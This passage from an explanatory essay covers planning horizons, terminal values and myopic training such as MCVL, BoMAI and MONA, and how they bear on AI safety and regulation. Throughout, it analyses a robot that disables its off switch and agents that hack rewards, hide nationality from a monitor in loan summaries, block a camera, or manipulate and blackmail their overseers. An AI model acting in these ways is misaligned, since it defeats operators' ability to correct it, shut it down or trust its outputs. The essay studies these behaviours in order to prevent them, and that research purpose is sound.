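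Very large searches can even make play worse. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained agents on five games using 16 or 18 simulations per move, then varied that number. More simulations kept improving play in Go on a small board and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. They made no difference in Pong, which the agent had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance declined once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because the model's errors accumulated.

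In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play chess without searching during play. They used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games. The network, which has 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. It plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, and it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

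Stockfish searches many moves ahead to produce its estimates, so the network trained on them learned the results of search without having to repeat it. The network plays at grandmaster level with no explicit search, so its planning horizon would be zero if only explicit search counted. The result does not rule out that the network works out some later moves internally.

### Why planners find overestimated states

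A planner picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highest because it is good or because the value function overestimates the state where it ends. Suppose 512 plans are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest score will be about 3 too high on average. With 10 plans, it would be about 1.5 too high. The effect is weaker when plans end in similar states and share their errors, as real plans often do, but a wider search still has more chances to find an overestimated state.

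This need not last. An agent that reaches an overrated state receives less reward than predicted, and training lowers the estimate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, show why this correction works poorly in TD-MPC2. They compared its value estimates with the average return over 100 episodes in which the learned policy acted without the planner:

| Task | Numbers set by each action | Overestimate |
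|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 38 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, "slide" task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

Errors in the value function can persist because of a mismatch between the data the planner collects and the learned policy. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny world that has two end states, one of which the value function overrates. From one starting point, looking one step ahead is enough for the planner to choose the better end state, worth 10. It never visits the overrated one, so the error remains. When the agent later starts from the other side, the same error leads it to the wrong end state. An agent that went to the state with the highest estimate would have visited the overrated state right away and corrected the error.

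Planning guarantees little protection against such errors, because the error bound's factor of γ^(H-1) is 0.98 for a three-step plan with γ = 0.99. Lin and colleagues propose training the learned policy to stay close to the planner's past actions, so that the value function has to estimate the value of fewer actions that are missing from the data. This change takes fewer than ten lines of code and greatly improved performance, particularly for humanoids.

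*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) makes three changes to this method. Its training targets combine three steps of reward before using a value estimate, and the learned model fills in rewards where the recorded data run out. Its planner subtracts a penalty from the terminal value when several value networks disagree about it. Its learned policy imitates the planner's actions more closely if those actions came from high-scoring episodes.

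They tested the changes by removing one at a time on the two tasks that had improved most. The numbers are averages over three training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

| Version | Balancing: return | Balancing: success | Hurdles: return | Hurdles: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Lin and colleagues | 98 ± 18 | 0% | 199 ± 13 | 0% |
| All three changes | 387 ± 255 | 19% | 466 ± 200 | 19% |
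| Without three-step targets | 186 ± 51 | 0% | 530 ± 275 | 47% |
| Without disagreement penalty | 206 ± 63 | 0% | 296 ± 21 | 0% |
| Without weighted imitation | 272 ± 221 | 15% | 231 ± 72 | 0% |

On the hurdles, the version without three-step targets scored higher than the full method. With three runs and such a wide spread, this difference could easily be chance, as could some of the others. Across 13 humanoid tasks, the full method averaged higher than Lin and colleagues' method on eight and lower on five.

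Boyalakuntla and colleagues did not measure how accurate the values were, so their results cannot show whether the changes improved accuracy. The disagreement penalty is still relevant to safety. Removing it lowered the average return on both tasks, so developers may have a practical reason to give the terminal value less weight in states that the networks disagree about.

### MuZero's model away from familiar behavior

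Errors in the learned model can also mislead a planner, because the model determines which state the value function evaluates. He et al. measured how well MuZero's model predicts the total reward from a sequence of actions. For the agent's usual behavior, the errors were close to zero over short sequences and grew with length. They then tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four actions in the other two tasks. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

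In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. A deeper search in such a model may miss a good plan because the model does not predict that the plan will go well.

He and colleagues next ran MuZero's search without its policy network. This worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. The policy network normally steers the search toward familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. These experiments used random play instead of the value network, so they show the limits of the model, not of the terminal value.

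To check MuZero's predictions, Guei and colleagues trained a second network to turn the model's internal states back into pictures of the game. The pictures became less accurate as the simulations got longer, especially in the Atari games. MuZero can still play well because its search averages many value estimates. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so the average was more accurate than a single estimate. Averaging did not help in Pong, apparently because most of the errors were in the same direction.

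In Gomoku, the search also simulated moves after the game was over, which MuZero had never seen in training. In one example, the search continued after Black had won and gave White five in a row, but the value still favored Black. On average, the values matched the real result for about ten simulated moves past the end. The value can therefore still reflect the outcome when the simulated position could not occur in a real game.

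If a robot has never touched its off switch, its learned model can introduce errors, as can its value function. The model may fail to predict that disabling the switch would work, or it may predict a large reward that does not exist.

### A wrong value can still be far-sighted

Very large errors in the terminal values can leave a far-sighted choice unchanged. With H at 5 and gamma at 0.99, the robot with one chance to disable its off switch still disables it when all its terminal values are 20 times too low. Disabling the switch then scores 2.91 + 4.76 = 7.67, and working scores 4.90 + 0.23 = 5.13. The robot would choose to work only if the values were more than 45 times too low.

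If the terminal values are too high, the planner can become too far-sighted. Suppose the robot has a single chance to go three steps without reward in order to raise all its later rewards by 1%. It would lose 2.97 in discounted reward and gain 0.97, so it should decline. But if every terminal value is 20 times too high, roughly the average error in the humanoid running task, the gain appears to be about 19 and the robot goes ahead.

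Value errors that differ from state to state can also make an agent miss a real opportunity. When Jordana and colleagues held the rod at angles that the training had not covered, the robot arm no longer always found its way around it, because the value was largely uninformative there. The arm still avoided collisions, because the planner checked for them within the simulated steps without relying on the value.

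The stuck arm's objective had not changed, though its behavior could look short-sighted. Training on more rod positions would probably have restored the detour. More training could likewise change the behavior of a robot that leaves its off switch alone only because its value function misestimates what would happen if it touched the switch.

### Using the value to screen updates

An agent can also use a learned estimate of long-run return to choose what it learns next. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes MCVL, a system that does this to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. In one test environment, the agent earns 1 per step for a diamond and loses 1 for a rock. A switch changes the recorded reward for a rock to +10, although the designers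 still want diamonds.

MCVL first trains on data without any hacking, here from a version of the environment with no switch. It thereby learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function. After that, it checks new experience as follows:

1. The agent takes a step and records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the record goes into the training data.
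2. If not, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates. Only one copy has the new record in its data.
3. The program runs both copies and scores their behavior by the predicted rewards over n steps plus the discounted value of what follows. It uses the reward model and value function as they were before the copies trained.
4. If the copy with the new record scores at least as well as the other, the program keeps the record. Otherwise it discards the record and restarts the episode.

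When the agent first sees a rock earn +10, the copy that learns from this reward starts to favor rocks. The old estimate still rates rocks as bad, so that copy gets the lower score and the program discards the record. The score has the same form as a planner's score with a terminal value, but the program uses it to compare possible future versions of the agent instead of plans.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid environments and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. Ordinary agents learned to exploit the faulty rewards. Agents with MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the reward the designers intended. In the robot tasks, the checks made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

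The two copies of the agent must be separated by enough training to behave differently. Comparing the agent before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking, because its behavior changed only after its value function had begun to assign the hack a higher value.

Much of the protection comes from the clean data. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the check and kept the original reward model fixed, this worked as well as training on the intended reward in five of the seven environments. It failed where that reward model had errors. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above what the robot could achieve, while its real performance collapsed.

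The researchers also prove a limit on the harm from each decision. If the estimate is within ε of the true return for both copies, then keeping a record can make the resulting agent at most 2ε worse than discarding it. When the copies run in the true environment, ε is at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward model and $\varepsilon_Q$ is the largest error in the value function. With gamma at 0.99, n at 100, a reward error of 0.01 and a value error of 1, this comes to about 1, so a single decision costs at most about 2. The limit applies to each decision separately, and the losses from many decisions could add up.

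MCVL protects whatever behavior the current estimate scores highly, whether or not the designers want it. Without clean initial data, it hacked as much as an ordinary agent, and Opryshko and colleagues warn that a bad initial estimate can entrench bad preferences. Suppose the robot's estimate already scores disabling its off switch highly, and its developers introduce a penalty of 100 for doing so. The reward in the first penalized record differs from the predicted reward, so the program runs its check. The copy that learns from the penalty leaves the switch alone, which the old estimate scores at 9.56, compared with 98.01 for the other copy, which disables the switch. Because that score is higher, the program would discard the record meant to correct the robot.

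## Ways to make the whole agent short-sighted, and what they cost

To make a planner ignore the distant future, a developer has to change what goes into its score. The simplest changes are to drop the terminal value, lower its discount factor, or have it estimate only K steps of reward. A developer can also set a time after which no reward counts, or replace the learned value with a person's judgment.

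### Changing the terminal value

Without a terminal value, the agent is a truncated planner. It loses the incentive to pursue rewards that arrive only after step H, but still pursues those that arrive sooner. It also can no longer work toward a distant goal without intermediate rewards.

Lowering gamma reduces the weight of distant reward if the developer lowers it both in the value function's training and in the planner's score. A K-step value function, which estimates only the next K steps of reward, excludes all reward after step H + K from the score. The table compares these changes on the robot's earlier tasks, with H at 5, exact values, and gamma at 0.99 unless the row gives another number.

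| Planner | Heads for the table 12 steps away | Leaves the switch alone (one early chance) | Leaves the switch alone (always within reach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full terminal value | Yes | No | No |
| No terminal value | No | Yes | No |
| Full terminal value, gamma 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| K-step value, K = 7 | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot has to look 12 steps ahead to find the table, but looking five steps ahead is enough to make it disable a switch that stays within reach. Any cutoff that lets it find the table therefore also lets it disable the switch.

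A gamma of 0.7 narrowly passes all three tests. If disabling the switch took one step instead of two, the robot would do it at any gamma above 0.5. A low gamma also makes the robot easy to distract. At 0.7, the cup delivery is worth only 0.20 from the starting point. If standing still earned 0.07 per step, doing so forever would be worth 0.23, so the robot would never deliver the cup. With a gamma of 0.99, it would still deliver the cup.

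Discounting also never reduces a reward to zero. With gamma at 0.7, a reward of a million that is 30 steps away still adds about 23 to a plan's score, whereas earning 1 per step forever adds 3.3. A K-step value excludes any reward beyond its cutoff, however large.

### The boxed agent

A planner with a K-step value always looks a fixed distance ahead of its current step, so a planned shutdown eventually comes within its horizon. The alternative is to set a fixed end time, after which nothing counts toward the agent's objective. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a theoretical agent of this kind, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

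BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a time limit. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, BoMAI receives zero reward for all the remaining steps before the door opens. BoMAI maximizes the total reward of the current episode and gives later episodes no weight.

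The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave the room until the episode ends. By then the episode's rewards are final, so money or computing power outside the room cannot increase them.

The agent still has incentives within the episode. Suppose the robot's reward stops for good after ten steps, and its operators also plan to switch it off then. Working is worth 9.56 and disabling the switch is worth 7.57, so the robot works. If they plan to switch it off after five steps instead, working is worth 4.90, which is less than 7.57, so the robot disables the switch. BoMAI likewise has a reason to keep its operator from opening the door early.

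BoMAI also has to learn that nothing outside can affect its reward, and its experience may not be enough to teach it this. In one model of the world, the reward is the number the operator types, while in another it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that believed the second model might trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the stored number.

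Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalizing models for the memory they use during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.01, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with 10⁻²⁰ times the other's weight. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen during the episode and updating it afterward, when memory carries no penalty. This only works for models in which outside events don't affect the current rewards.

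They prove that the probability of lasting safety approaches 1 as β approaches zero. "Safety" here means that, from some episode onward, the agent always plans with a model in which its actions cannot affect its current rewards by way of the outside world. The proof needs two main assumptions:

- The true environment is among the models the agent considers. To ensure this, the agent has to consider an enormous range of models, including one that simulates the entire world.
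- Any sufficiently accurate model of the unsafe kind needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that successful programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This is thin support for a claim about models of the whole world.

The theorem does not cover the early episodes. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that opening the door ends its reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. A human mentor, who takes over for a whole episode when the agent expects to learn a lot from it, could demonstrate this. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

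No real computer could run BoMAI. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still describes it as impractical. The box also rules out most jobs, since the agent can only exchange text with one person.

The agent also has a reason to give answers that are convincing but may not be correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. They are more concerned about blackmail, because the agent could threaten to cause harm outside. But the agent would need the operator's help to carry out the threat, so the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

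If an operator asks BoMAI for a ten-year plan, the results will arrive long after the episode ends, so the reward can reflect only what the operator thinks of the plan.

### MONA: training on an overseer's judgment

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, made this kind of judgment the basis of a practical training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They trained agents to choose the action with the highest value of

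$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. No later reward appears in the formula.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which no single step is enough to earn the unintended reward. In the earlier example, an agent writes tests and then a program to pass them. Suppose easy tests earn 0.4 and lead to a reward of 1.0 for the program, while thorough tests earn 0.5 and lead to 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces writing easy tests because the total reward is higher, at 1.4 rather than 1.1. MONA splits each recorded episode into single steps before the usual update, so it reinforces writing thorough tests, which earn 0.5 rather than 0.4. The program's reward then affects only how the agent writes programs.

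Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action, its immediate reward, and the overseer's approval, but not any later state or reward. It can still gain, then, by misleading the overseer about its present action. Training no longer rewards long schemes, but a model might still pursue them because of tendencies it already had.

### Three experiments

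Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same reward for each step in both methods.

**Writing tests and code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rated the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list already in order and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

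The researchers had told the model to act like a bad programmer because it was already too good at these problems for training to show much improvement. They think this instruction subtly affected what it learned.

The model summarized an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. In the data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, but the balance of income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and -1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

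With ordinary training, the model exceeded that limit without alerting the monitor. It wrote more negative summaries for English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, and then used their tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The monitor may not have taught the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model with ordinary training still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention it.

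An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent could collect the reward twice by blocking the camera with a box before pushing two boxes in. The approval came from the value function of a policy that pushes in one box as intended, plus varying amounts of random error.

With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents that optimized reward over more steps learned to block the camera. Without any approval, an agent had to optimize over more steps to do the task at all. MONA also retrained an agent that initially always blocked the camera.

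A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but did not settle on it, so there was no hacking for MONA to prevent.

The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the first result depends partly on the rater's preferences. In a 2025 podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, who worked on MONA, why the MONA model did not write trivial tests anyway, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner thought the rater probably favored thorough tests a little, despite its instructions. If trivial and thorough tests had earned the same approval, MONA training would not have favored either, and the result would have depended on which kind the model already tended to write.

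### The cost in performance

A MONA agent's capability depends on the approval it receives. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of continuing with an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In each state, it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterward. It can therefore do better than an agent that only imitates the expert, but it won't learn a strategy whose merit isn't reflected in the approval.

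Their example of such a loss is move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Filan doubted the example because commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. Filan thinks some opening moves discovered by Go programs are better examples, since people may need to look ten moves ahead to understand them.

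Filan suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's value function as the approval signal, to measure how far the program could surpass the amateur. Lindner expected MONA agents to become considerably better than their overseers in many areas, because recognizing a good research proposal is easier than thinking of one.

Overseers also have to judge individual steps, which takes more work than checking a final result. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking in those systems. They expected the method to become useful once developers could no longer do so.

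### Why a learned critic cannot supply the approval

A planner with H = 1 and a terminal value scores an action by $r + \gamma V(s')$. This score has the same form as MONA's objective, with $\gamma V(s')$ in place of the approval. If a critic trained on outcomes supplied the approval, the agent would optimize one step at a time and still pursue long-run reward.

For the robot with one chance to disable its switch, an exact critic would give 98.01 for starting to disable it and 8.56 for working. Adding the immediate reward of 1 for working raises the latter to 9.56, so both scores are the same as before. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that a MONA agent whose approval equals the optimal value follows an optimal policy. They present this as evidence that MONA can perform well, but such approval also restores every incentive behind the optimal policy.

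A human overseer who saw no use in touching the switch might rate that step 0 and working 5. The robot would then work and leave the switch alone because the overseer did not approve of touching it, no matter how much reward might have followed.

An experiment with the loan task showed how easily approval can come to depend on outcomes again. The researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let that copy make the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent in training could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the fixed copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

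Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest source is an overseer who asks, "Would this action help me finish the task myself?" It is also the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan. The researchers usually prefer an overseer who judges whether the action will help the agent, without seeing what the agent does next.

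A prediction market might produce better judgments, but it could also reward a hack that nobody has explained. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without saying why. Running the agent to the end in an accurate simulation restores most of the incentives of ordinary training, and running it to the end in the real environment restores all of them.

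Developers can also combine approval with a short plan. One variant of MONA sums the reward over M further steps, then adds the overseer's approval for what comes next. This is a planner's score with the overseer's approval in place of the learned terminal value. It again gives the agent an incentive to act for rewards that arrive within those steps. In the camera task, longer horizons tended to improve performance but made hacking more common.

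But a longer horizon does not always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent looking one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91, while one looking two steps ahead earns -91. For the same reason, they cannot guarantee that a short horizon rules out every long hack. An agent may take the first steps of a hack for their immediate reward, and then be close enough to exploit the rest.

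### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that training agents on one step at a time has major drawbacks and that its safety benefits were unclear. In ordinary training, an agent that sends an email can be rewarded after the answer arrives. In one-step training, an overseer has to score the email immediately and must guess what the answer will be.

Suppose the overseer scores each action only after watching the whole trajectory. If the agent's first n actions mislead the overseer into thinking that the final state is excellent, the overseer will give all n actions high scores, and training will reinforce the entire plan. The overseer will have assigned credit from the outcome back to the earlier steps, just as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

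Ngo thought that predicting the trajectory could have the same effect. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue. If the imagined book is persuasive, or likely to sell, the first paragraph gets a high score. An overseer who cannot predict in such detail is harder to manipulate this way, but also cannot supervise complicated work. To approve the right bolts for a rocket, for example, the overseer may have to know months in advance what the agent will need.

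Ngo also showed that any approval function M is the optimal action-value function of some ordinary reward function:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

This is the Bellman equation rearranged. If the robot with the cup is two steps from the table, a step toward the table gets an approval of 9.9 and the best next action gets 10. With gamma at 0.99, the equivalent reward for that step is 9.9 - 0.99 × 10 = 0. The equivalent reward for the delivery itself is 10, because nothing follows it, and both values match the robot's original rewards.

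One reply was that this equivalence alone doesn't show that an agent will tend to seek power. Even random scores correspond to some reward function, yet an agent that follows them does not tend to seek power. The tendency depends on how the overseer arrives at the scores.

Another defender of the method argued that small mistakes in a reward function can encourage catastrophic behavior, whereas small mistakes in approval probably will not. For example, if an agent starts to take over the world to collect more berries, its overseer can disapprove of the first steps. Ngo answered that a reward function could also penalize those steps if the overseer noticed them. The two agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge actions other than by estimating their consequences. The defender also expected overseers to have help that made them more capable than the agents they trained.

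Lindner gave a different answer in 2025. He accepted that a policy of long-term manipulation could be optimal even under myopic training, but thought training was unlikely to find it. Training improves behavior gradually, and the early steps of a hack usually look strange to an overseer, so they earn less approval than ordinary work.

Filan imagined an exception in which an AI that makes chemicals happens to make one that slightly impairs its overseer's judgment. The overseer foresees being pleased with the product and approves now, so every small increase in the effect earns more approval. Filan concluded that approval fails when an overseer can predict that an action will lead to a good-looking result but can't tell that the way it gets there is bad. Lindner agreed that this could happen with a prediction market, but thought it unlikely with a person who was thinking the plan through.

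The loan experiment with the fixed copy supports Ngo's central point, because the hack returned when approval was based on outcomes. The other experiments support the defenders on small tasks, where rough approval of single steps was enough to produce useful work. They do not test whether people could supervise something like a rocket this way.

### When the reward already contains the future

Dropping the terminal value makes the whole agent short-sighted only if the reward describes the present. Many developers learn a reward function from human choices between short clips of behavior. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that people often choose a clip because of what they expect to happen afterward, so the learned reward can already include the value of later outcomes. For example, someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may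 dislike the taste of vegetables and choose them for their health.

Marklund and colleagues model a person who compares two clips, judging each by its rewards plus the long-run value of its last state. The usual learning method assumes that only the rewards matter. If both clips start in the same state and last one step, the person's choice depends on the difference in value between the two end states, but the learning method treats it as a difference in reward. They prove that with enough such comparisons, the learned reward function equals the long-run value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned function is a mixture of reward and value.

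A planner with this reward function is far-sighted even without a terminal value. It resembles the robot in Demski's argument, whose reward at each step was the long-run value of the state it entered.

Adding up such a reward over many steps can fail badly. Marklund and colleagues show this with three states:

- The common state gives a reward of 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and moves to the instrumental state.
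- The instrumental state gives -1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal state.
- The terminal state gives a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

With M at 20 and ε at 1/15, one trip around the three states takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best the agent can do. The instrumental state is valuable because the large reward comes next. If the common state's value is set to zero, the instrumental state's value is 16.8 and the terminal state's is 18.9.

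If the agent receives these values as rewards and maximizes its average reward, it stays in the instrumental state forever. Staying there earns 16.8 per step. Going around earns about 2.1 per step, because the agent then spends most of its time in the common state. Under the true reward function, staying earns -1 per step, the worst possible result.

With these numbers, the agent gets stuck if value makes up more than about 13% of the learned reward and true reward makes up the rest. If M is 1,000 and ε is 0.001, about 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share, however small, is enough once M is sufficiently large and ε is sufficiently small.

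The robot with the cup can get stuck in the same way. Beside the table, delivering the cup scores 10 and waiting scores 9.9, because the robot can still deliver on the next step. If it maximizes only the next score, it delivers the cup, but if it adds up the scores over an unlimited future, it never delivers, because waiting forever is worth 990. MONA's approval is also a judgment about the future, so an agent that added up approval over many steps could have the same problem.

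Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for a three-state example, but they describe a similar case from earlier research. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. The learned reward was high there, and finishing the level would have ended the game.

They also describe how this could make an agent avoid shutdown. If people want the agent to shut down, they may prefer clips in which it moves closer to shutting down. The learned reward function then gives reward for getting closer, and an agent that maximizes the sum of this reward can get more by never completing the shutdown.

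One possible remedy is to score each action by how much worse it is than the best one available. For an agent beside the table, delivering the cup scores 0 and waiting scores -0.1, so adding up the scores no longer favors waiting. Marklund and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this method preserves the best policy when the scores are exact, but that agents trained on approximate scores did poorly.

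## What a horizon limit must cover and how to test it

A rule or safety argument that relies on a short horizon has to cover every part of the agent through which later reward can influence a choice, not just the planning horizon H.

| Part of the agent | What to specify | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | The most steps the agent ever simulates, including the deepest branch of a tree search | A search that is shallow on average can follow some moves much further |
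| Terminal value | Whether there is one, its discount factor and training target, and any cap on the steps it covers | A one-step planner can act for reward hundreds of steps away |
| Time limits | Whether training treats them as termination or truncation, and whether the agent knows the time left | Short episodes can produce a value that looks past their end |
| Reward | Who or what supplies it, and whether it reflects expected later outcomes | A planner without a terminal value can still pursue the long run |
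| Policy network | Whether it proposes or chooses actions, and what its training maximizes | Long-run preferences can survive the removal of the terminal value |

The policy network is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the planner's score.

### A robot that meets the cap

Suppose a regulator caps the planning horizon H at five steps. TD-MPC simulates five steps, so a robot that uses it already complies. With gamma at 0.99 and an accurate terminal value, the robot still disables its off switch if it has one chance. The regulator then bans terminal values too, and the developer deletes that term from the planner's score. Without it, working scores 4.90 and disabling the switch scores 2.91, so the robot should leave the switch alone.

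But a planner can choose only among the plans it evaluates. In TD-MPC, some of these come from the learned policy, which favors actions with high long-run value. If a developer saved computing time by taking every plan from that policy, all of them might begin by disabling the switch. The planner would then pick the best of them, which scores 2.91, without evaluating the plan that scores 4.90.

TD-MPC itself would probably avoid this, because 512 of its candidates are random. But the policy could still determine which plan wins a tie. For the robot with the cup, every five-step plan scores zero without a terminal value, so if the program breaks ties in favor of the policy's suggestion, the robot heads for the door.

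A value learned from real experience can also undo a safety measure in the planner's model. Holtman designed an agent with an emergency stop button that plans in an imaginary version of the world, where pressing the button does not stop it. The agent therefore has no direct reason to guard the button, although it might block access to the button as a first step toward threatening people. If a developer shortened this agent's plans and added a terminal value learned in the real world, where the button works, that value would be low when the agent is about to be stopped. The agent would then have a direct reason to guard the button.

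### The definition of a long-term planning agent

In 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell published a proposal in *Science* for regulating "long-term planning agents". CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research center at Berkeley, quotes the main recommendation that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

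The host of the Center for AI Policy podcast read out the definition of a long-term planning agent in an interview with Cohen that year. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon".

This definition depends on how an algorithm compares plans, not on how many steps it simulates. A three-step planner with a terminal value and a gamma of 0.99 compares plans by their estimated return over an effective horizon of 100 steps. Its designers added the terminal value for that purpose, so the planner fits the definition if 100 steps counts as long. Cohen also called reinforcement learning agents with long horizons the central example in current research. A truncated planner that simulates five steps would not normally fit.

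The definition gives no number for "long", and a number of steps alone would not be enough because steps can differ in duration. MuZero's effective horizon in Atari is 333 moves, or about 22 seconds of play. An agent that makes one decision a day would cover almost a year in the same number of steps. A legal limit would therefore have to give a length of time as well.

It is also unclear whether the definition covers agents that do not search. The chess network trained on Stockfish's estimates chooses moves for their long-term results, but it only rates the available moves, so a lawyer could argue that it does not produce plans. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because they should not act far beyond human ability. That exemption should not extend to a network that imitates a far-sighted program.

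Cohen wants to ban only the long-term planning agents that might be able to escape human control, and suggests dangerous capabilities and the amount of training computation as rough ways to identify them. Today's TD-MPC robots would fit the definition of a long-term planning agent, but developers could still build them.

### Proposals since 2025

Some newer proposals limit quantities that are easily confused with the planning horizon. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025), for example, proposes capping the number of actions an agent carries out before a person has to step in. The paper also argues that thresholds on training computation miss agents that gain much of their ability from reasoning and search while they run. The European Union's AI Act uses such a threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic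 operations.

Under this proposal, developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a maximum length for unsupervised sequences, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. In the simplest version, the agent may take T actions in a row if there is enough evidence that every sequence of T - 1 actions has very low risk.

A robot that plans five steps ahead and replans after each one can take thousands of actions, so a cap on H does not limit the length of its action sequences. Limiting the number of actions does not make a robot myopic either. A robot that has to stop after ten actions may choose them for their effect on the distant future, and it needs only two to disable its switch. No single action disables the switch, so evidence about single actions would wrongly suggest that two in a row are safe. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk and offers the rule as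 a starting point.

Osogami also suggests building the limit into the agent's objective, so that the agent either finishes in time or shuts itself down. That could make the agent short-sighted if no reward after the limit counted, as with the boxed agent's fixed end time. The value function would also have to learn to ignore that reward.

Osogami also observes that an agent might find a good sequence of steps by searching, then train its language model to produce the whole sequence at once. The agent would then no longer need the search, just as the chess network does not need Stockfish's search. This observation applies equally to a cap on H.

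*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes regulating agency directly, as a measurable property separate from intelligence. Other recent work uses "horizon" in ways that a regulator could easily confuse with H. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, calls a task long-horizon if it requires many decisions in sequence. The "limited planning horizon" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* applies only to training.

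### Carlsmith's case for short-sighted systems

Developers would have more reason to accept a limit on the whole agent if short-sighted agents could do important work. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith argues that they could do much of the research needed to make AI safe. They could write papers that people and other AIs review soon afterward, run short experiments, look for bugs in code and test security.

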